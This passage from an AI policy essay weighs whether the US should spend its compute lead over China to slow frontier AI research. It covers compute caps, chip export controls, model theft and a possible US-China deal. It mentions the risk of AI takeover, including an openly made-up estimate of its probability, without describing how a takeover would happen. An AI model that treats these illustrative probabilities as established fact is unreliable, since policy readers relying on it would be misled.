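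At that combined 10%, the American lab, with 3.5 times its rival's compute, does research at 46% to 59% of the rival's speed. The group also suggests letting labs use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Chinese models trail by about seven months on average, so this rule could give American researchers slightly worse AI help than their Chinese rivals have.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move some of that compute out of capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the 3.5-to-1 example, this cap leaves the American lab at 62% to 72% of the rival's speed, so a seven-month lead in methods would last about 18 to 25 months if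 the rival kept a steady pace. That is longer than the one-year delay, but Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

The benefit of going slower is even harder to estimate than the downside. In an example with made-up numbers, AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Using up the lead would be well worth it if those numbers were right, but they are assumptions about how well safety work succeeds.

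These calculations all compare an American lab with a Chinese one. Other American labs have similar amounts of compute, so a company that was the only one to give up 71% of its research capacity would soon fall behind them. A government rule that binds every American lab avoids this problem. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends another option, in which one company stops capability research, moves those staff to safety and products, and resumes if the others don't follow.

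### Ordinary safety rules cost far less

Scott Alexander makes a much smaller claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), about rules like California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious problems. Alexander puts the cost of testing at perhaps $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6, or about a thousandth. People at AI labs suggested that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. Alexander guesses that the next round of rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, would add another 1%.

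A tenfold American compute advantage would then shrink to about 9.8-fold. If the estimate is too low and the rules reduce the advantage by 10%, it would still be ninefold, and research would slow by only about 8% even in an automated lab. Alexander adds that such rules might help the United States on balance, because SB 53 also makes companies report how they protect their models from theft.

A lab that spends 2% more on training for safety gives up almost none of its lead, so safety rules that add only this much expense shouldn't lose it the race. We can't conclude much about pacing from this, because a lab that slows to its rival's speed gives up its whole advantage in research speed.

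### Three ways to lose the lead

Parrack raises three objections to relying on the compute advantage. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. In AI Futures Project's pooling scenario, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of China's national project. The company could still slow down to the project's speed, but that would take 50% to 67% of its chips, leaving much less for safety. It couldn't stay twice as fast at either exponent.

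Pooling has a drawback for China too. In that scenario, the project takes two-thirds of the country's compute, so the United States would have an even larger advantage in running AI across its economy. That advantage doesn't help if the research race is what matters.

The second objection is that export controls might fail during a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips.

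Those figures are for new chips, but in a fast-growing industry new chips soon outnumber old ones. Suppose the United States starts with nine times China's compute, the combined stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, and two-thirds of the new chips go to the United States. The national ratio then falls from 9 to 2.8. If the ratio between the leading labs falls in proportion, from 3.5 to 1.1, the American lab needs over 90% of its compute to keep pace with the Chinese lab.

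Failed chip controls therefore threaten the plan much more than the burden of ordinary safety rules does, and the future of those controls is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as a choice between deals with China and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. IFP proposes that the government prepare to shift compute from dangerous kinds of automated research to deployment and safety, while also tightening chip controls to gain time.

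Parrack's third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A lab that aims to match its rival has to know how fast the rival is going, which is hard to judge because Chinese labs also have unreleased models. If the leader falls three months behind, it can move chips back into research and, at full speed, catch up in two to three and a half months, provided the rival's pace stays steady. This may not work in an intelligence explosion, where the rival's better models would speed up its research further. The leader might also notice too late, or have promised the chips to customers. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies improve their monitoring of foreign AI development and compute, which would make a late discovery less likely.

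The size of the risk also depends on where Chinese progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it is better to ask what the gap would become if American labs slowed down. They separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. *America First* argues that Chinese models rely enough on American ones that an American slowdown would probably slow them as well, and AI Futures Project agrees. A leader that slows down therefore doesn't lose its lead immediately, though in Gan's example the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

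Theft could end the lead much faster. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas argues that if an automated researcher were stolen, American labs would have no lead left to spend on safety. Parrack treats poor security as a reason to slow down, because slowing down gives labs time to fix it. But the extra time only helps if labs use it to improve security, and a slower pace also gives spies longer to steal each model before a better one replaces it.

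### Is the lead worth as much as both sides think?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a small advantage in models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, logistics and putting AI to use also matter. Dan Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency give this doubt some support, because about seven times as much compute has produced a lead of only six to nine months.

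Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that China's strategy is to accept AI models a year or two behind America's for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry, and to try to get AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. He calls this practical unless superintelligence is close, in which case America's lead of a year or two could matter more than China's robots and drones.

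Parrack's second argument for pacing partly answers these critics. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment (8.5 units to China's 0.5). This assumes a single American research project. If three companies each matched China's entire research effort, the ratio would be 15. But Bauschard's objection still applies, because extra AI workers in data centers don't by themselves build factories or power plants.

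If the critics are right, the leader risks less by slowing down, because its lead is less valuable. But there is also less reason to slow down if AI research never speeds up dramatically. The choice is hardest if an intelligence explosion is likely, because the lead and the danger are then both greatest.

### An agreement instead of a race

Other critics object to racing itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes both the idea that whoever builds human-level AI first wins and the thinking about compute behind American export controls. *Please don't win the AI race* argues that pushing to win would be a disastrous mistake even if American superintelligence were certain to be obedient and in the right hands. It asks American readers to imagine that China's public models are about six months ahead and that the true gap is unclear. A compounding compute lead would make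 the country behind more afraid, as it does in *AI 2027*.

Slowing to China's speed reduces this danger only partly, because China would still be behind and couldn't easily verify that American labs were holding back or would continue to. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that game theory rules out a slowdown by one side, and surveys ways for each country to check the other. Parrack's arithmetic is a reasonable reply if the US slows only to China's speed, but not if it slows further, which would use up its lead unless China slowed too.

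A compute lead may help bring about an agreement but also make its terms harder to settle. Anthropic thinks talks on safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also wants America to use its leverage, by threatening to throttle China unless it joins a mutual deal. But Salib argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and Parrack's plan of matching China's research speed would preserve that kind of American lead. The United States could adopt Parrack's plan alone, but it would probably have to let the gap close to get China to sign a treaty.
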